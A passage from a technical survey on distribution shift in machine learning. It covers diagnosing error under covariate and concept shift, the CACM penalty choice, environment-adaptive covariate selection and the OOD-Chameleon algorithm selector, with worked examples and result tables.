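An analyst who has some labels from the new place can ask a more modest question, namely how much of a model's extra error comes from a change in P(X) and how much from a change in P(Y given X). Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, whose *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* introduced the three-part formula used in WhyShift, estimate the parts with an ordinary classifier. Suppose the planner's model has these average errors:

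| | Share of old town | Share of new town | Error in old town | Error in new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flats | 80% | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Houses | 20% | 80% | 2 | 4 |

The overall error rises from 1.2 to 3.4. The procedure is as follows:

1. Train a classifier to guess from the covariates which town a household comes from. With equal samples, it gives flats a 20% probability of being from the new town and houses 80%.
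2. Weight each old household by its probability of being new, and each new household by its probability of being old. Both samples then consist half of flats and half of houses.
3. Compute the model's error on the two weighted samples, which is 1.5 for the old households and 2.5 for the new ones.
4. Take the differences along the sequence 1.2, 1.5, 2.5, 3.4.

The change in P(Y given X) accounts for the middle step, which is 1.0 of the 2.2 increase, or 45%. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts with a simpler split, which changes the mix of homes first and then P(Y given X). The values are then 1.2, 1.8 and 3.4, so the change in P(Y given X) accounts for 73% of the increase. Both figures are valid. They differ because P(Y given X) changed only for houses, and the second method counts more houses. An analyst should therefore not read much into the exact percentages. The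 paper then searches for subgroups with a large loss in performance, after a domain expert has set the smallest group and the smallest loss worth reporting.

The parts are more useful as a guide to remedies. Cai and colleagues tested this by predicting employment from census data, with shifts whose cause they knew:

| Training data and test data | Main source of the drop | Remedy | Accuracy before and after |
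|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia without education levels, tested on Maryland | P(Y given X) | Add education as a covariate | 61%, 70% |
| Only people up to 25, tested on all ages | P(X), mostly people rare in training | Collect data on all ages | 66%, 73% |
| Too many people up to 25, tested on all ages | P(X), with more of the drop on people present in training | Reweight the training data | 69%, 80% |

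In the first row, the diagnosis shows that the relation changed but doesn't identify education as the missing variable. Cai and colleagues knew this because they had removed it, but an analyst would have to guess.

The split can also explain why a remedy failed. Cai and colleagues applied the split to a neural network that, like DIP, is trained to find features with the same distribution in the old and new data. On satellite images, the network lost less accuracy than ERM to changes in the features' distribution but more to changes in the relation between features and label, and it did no better overall.

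### No single penalty suits every setting

Many training methods penalize a statistical dependence that a model based only on causes would not have. In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) argue that the right penalty depends on how the spurious covariate became related to the target.

The planner's examples show why. Let all independent terms have variance 1. In the anti-causal chain X₁ → Y → X₂, floor area (X₁) and the bill (X₂) have covariance 1, but they are independent among households with the same use (Y). If income instead affects both use and the price of the car, and a lottery allocates homes, floor area and the car's price are independent overall. Among households with the same use, their covariance is −1/3, because a household with a small home and high use is probably rich. A penalty on overall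 dependence is therefore right for the second case and wrong for the first. The opposite holds for a penalty on dependence given Y.

Kaur and colleagues work with classification, where an attribute such as colour or background is spuriously related to the label. They distinguish four relations and derive what the causal features must satisfy in each:

| Relation between attribute and label | The causal features are independent of the attribute |
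|---|---|
| Independent | both overall and within each label |
| Causal (the label affects the attribute) | within each label |
| Confounded | overall |
| Selected (the two affect which cases enter the data) | within each label |

If the causal features also vary between environments, these conditions hold only within each environment. No entry in the right-hand column covers all four rows, and Kaur and colleagues proved that no single independence condition on the features, attributes and label can. Any method with one fixed condition fails, for at least one data-generating process, to find a predictor with the same risk in every environment.

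The theorem seems to be a weaker objection to IRM than to methods that match feature distributions. Kaur and colleagues assume that the distribution of the label given the causal features never changes, which is close to the condition IRM is designed to enforce. IRM's target was (1, 0) in both of the planner's examples above. The objection applies to IRM mainly when the environment label is the spurious attribute, for instance when an analyst treats photos with land backgrounds and photos with water backgrounds as two environments.

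Their own method, causally adaptive constraint minimization (CACM), asks the user to state the relation for each attribute and then applies the matching penalty. They tested it against 15 existing methods on digits, images of toys, and photos of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The accuracies in per cent on new data (for the birds, accuracy in the worst group) were:

| Data and shifted attributes | ERM | IRM | Best of the 15 | CACM |
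|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour | 30.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| Digits, rotation | 61.9 | 61.2 | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| Digits, both | 25.2 | 39.6 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Toys, lighting | 65.5 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 85.4 |
| Toys, camera angle | 78.6 | 75.7 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Toys, both | 64.0 | 61.7 | 64.2 | 69.6 |
| Birds, background | 66.0 | 61.2 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Birds, background and weather | 37.0 | 37.7 | 64.7 | 70.5 |

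CACM's advantage is large when the label affects the attribute (colour, lighting, background) and absent when the attribute is independent of the label (rotation, camera angle). Part of this advantage may come from the attribute labels CACM used, which most of the other methods did not get on the digit and toy images. In a synthetic test where the other methods could use the attribute to define environments, the best of them reached 75.0% and CACM reached 89.3%.

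A more direct test holds the information fixed and varies the penalty. For toys with shifted lighting, the correct penalty gave 85.4%. Leaving out the environment lowered it to 79.7%, leaving out the label to 76.2%, and leaving out both to 72.7%. On synthetic data, applying the penalty within labels did better for causal and selected attributes, while applying it within environments alone did better for confounded ones, as the theory predicts.

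CACM thus requires the user to know the type of relation between an attribute and the label. Data can show whether the two are related. They can also reveal the type if the analyst observes every attribute, all the related attributes have the same type of relation, and the causal features do not vary with the environment. Otherwise, Kaur and colleagues concede, the causal, confounded and selected types are indistinguishable in the observed data. They argue that the type of relation is still much easier to supply than a full causal graph.

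### Choosing covariates for each environment

Zuo and Wang's *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* leaves the choice open until the analyst has seen the inputs from the new place. Their main example has a missing cause:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise and X = C₁ − C₂ + noise,

where all four independent terms have variance 1 and nobody observes C₁. For the planner, C₁ could be income, C₂ the size of the home, and X the price of the car, which is lower if the family spends more on housing.

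If the training towns are all alike, least squares predicts 1.5C₂ + 0.5X. Its risk is 1.5, compared with 2 for C₂ alone. If the variance of the noise in X rises to q, the risk becomes 1.25 + 0.25q, so the planner should drop X once q exceeds 3. In general, if β is the weight on X in the pooled fit and d is the change in the mean of C₁ from its training average, C₂ alone is better exactly when

Var(X) − Var(C₂) > [2 + (2 − β)d²]/β.

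The planner can compute the left side from a survey. More varied homes raise both variances equally, so they do not affect the choice. A change in average income only raises the threshold, because the car then helps detect the change. Extra noise in X raises the left side and can make the car harmful.

The algorithm learns such a rule from data instead of deriving it:

1. Fit a predictor for each candidate set of covariates to the pooled training data.
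2. Summarize the covariates in each training environment, for example by their standard deviations and correlations.
3. Measure the error of every predictor in every training environment.
4. Train a selector, such as a small decision tree, that maps the summary to the predictor with the lowest error.
5. In the new environment, compute the summary and use the predictor the selector picks, or a weighted average of several.

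In simulations of the example, the selector had an average error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always keeping X and 3.38 for always dropping it. With few training environments and very noisy outcomes, the selector did worse than always keeping X (2.80 against 2.49). The selector could not learn when to drop X if no training environment had disturbed X.

Zuo and Wang also tried two real regression problems. The first predicts hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from four weather variables and treats each of 730 days as an environment. The second predicts the logarithm of income from census data, with 50 states and Puerto Rico as environments. It has 590 covariate columns, too many to try every subset, so a variant of the algorithm gives each column a weight between 0 and 1. The contextual model in the table lets every coefficient vary with the summary. These are the mean squared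 errors in held-out environments:

| Method | Bicycle rentals | Log income |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Anchor regression | 35.10 | 0.6153 |
| ICP | 47.44 | not run |
| Adaptive selection | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Contextual model | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

Adaptive selection improved on least squares by 3.7% in one problem and 0.4% in the other, where the gain is small relative to the variation between groups of states. ICP found no stable set of weather variables and predicted a constant. The contextual model did better in both problems, but it is riskier. With a simpler, fixed summary, its error on the income data rose to 1.18, compared with 0.6152 for adaptive selection, mostly because Alaska's summary was far outside the range of the other states.

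As with higher incomes and a tax on cars, some shifts look the same in a survey. In the missing-cause example, suppose that the planner's survey shows the variance of X to be 6 higher than before, with everything else unchanged. The extra variation could come from income or from noise in car prices. With the weights above, the risks are:

| Source of the extra variation | C₂ alone | C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|
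| Income (C₁) | 8 | 3 |
| Noise in X | 2 | 3 |

The covariates have the same distribution in both cases, so any rule based only on them must make the same choice in both and be wrong in one. Zuo and Wang studied linear models where environments shift means or add noise. They proved that the covariates' means and covariances determine the best set if changes that affect the covariates in the same way also have the same effect on Y's mean and its covariances with the covariates. This condition can fail only because of an unobserved cause of Y.

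### Learning which algorithm to use

Jiang and Teney (2024), in *OOD-Chameleon*, apply the same idea to whole training algorithms. They created many datasets with known shifts, ran five algorithms on each, and trained a small neural network to predict from a dataset's properties which algorithms would do well. The network recommends algorithms for a new dataset before anyone has trained a model on it.

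Each dataset has two classes and one binary spurious attribute. Jiang and Teney varied three imbalances in the training data: how often the attribute agrees with the label, how common each label is, and how common each attribute value is. The selector's inputs are these three numbers, the sample size, the number of input dimensions, and a measure of how easily a model can learn the attribute. It chooses among ERM, group DRO, oversampling small groups, undersampling large ones, and logit adjustment, which changes the loss to favour small groups.

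The table gives the average error in the worst group, in per cent, for models built on ResNet18, a standard image network. The selector was trained only on tasks made from the face photos in CelebA.

| Choice of algorithm | CelebA, new tasks | MetaShift (cats and dogs) |
|---|---|---|
| Always ERM | 57.8 | 47.1 |
| Always undersampling | 49.8 | 40.1 |
| Learned selector | 47.7 | 39.0 |
| Best algorithm for each task | 44.9 | 36.4 |

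The selector beat every fixed choice and transferred to different images. But always undersampling achieved about 80% of the selector's improvement over ERM on CelebA and nearly 90% on MetaShift.

A decision tree did almost as well as the neural network (48.1 on CelebA), and its rules are easy to read. It selects undersampling when the shift is severe and the dataset is not too small, and logit adjustment when the shift is large but data are scarce. Group DRO also suits large shifts with enough data. For mild shifts, ERM or oversampling is best.

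These rules do not apply directly to the planner's problem. Undersampling and logit adjustment need groups defined by label and attribute, which a continuous target does not provide, and the candidates do not include IRM or anchor regression. The selector's inputs also measure the strength of a correlation in the training data but not its cause, so the selector would recommend the same method for an anti-causal attribute and a confounded one with the same imbalances. Jiang and Teney call tests on naturally occurring shifts a crucial next step.
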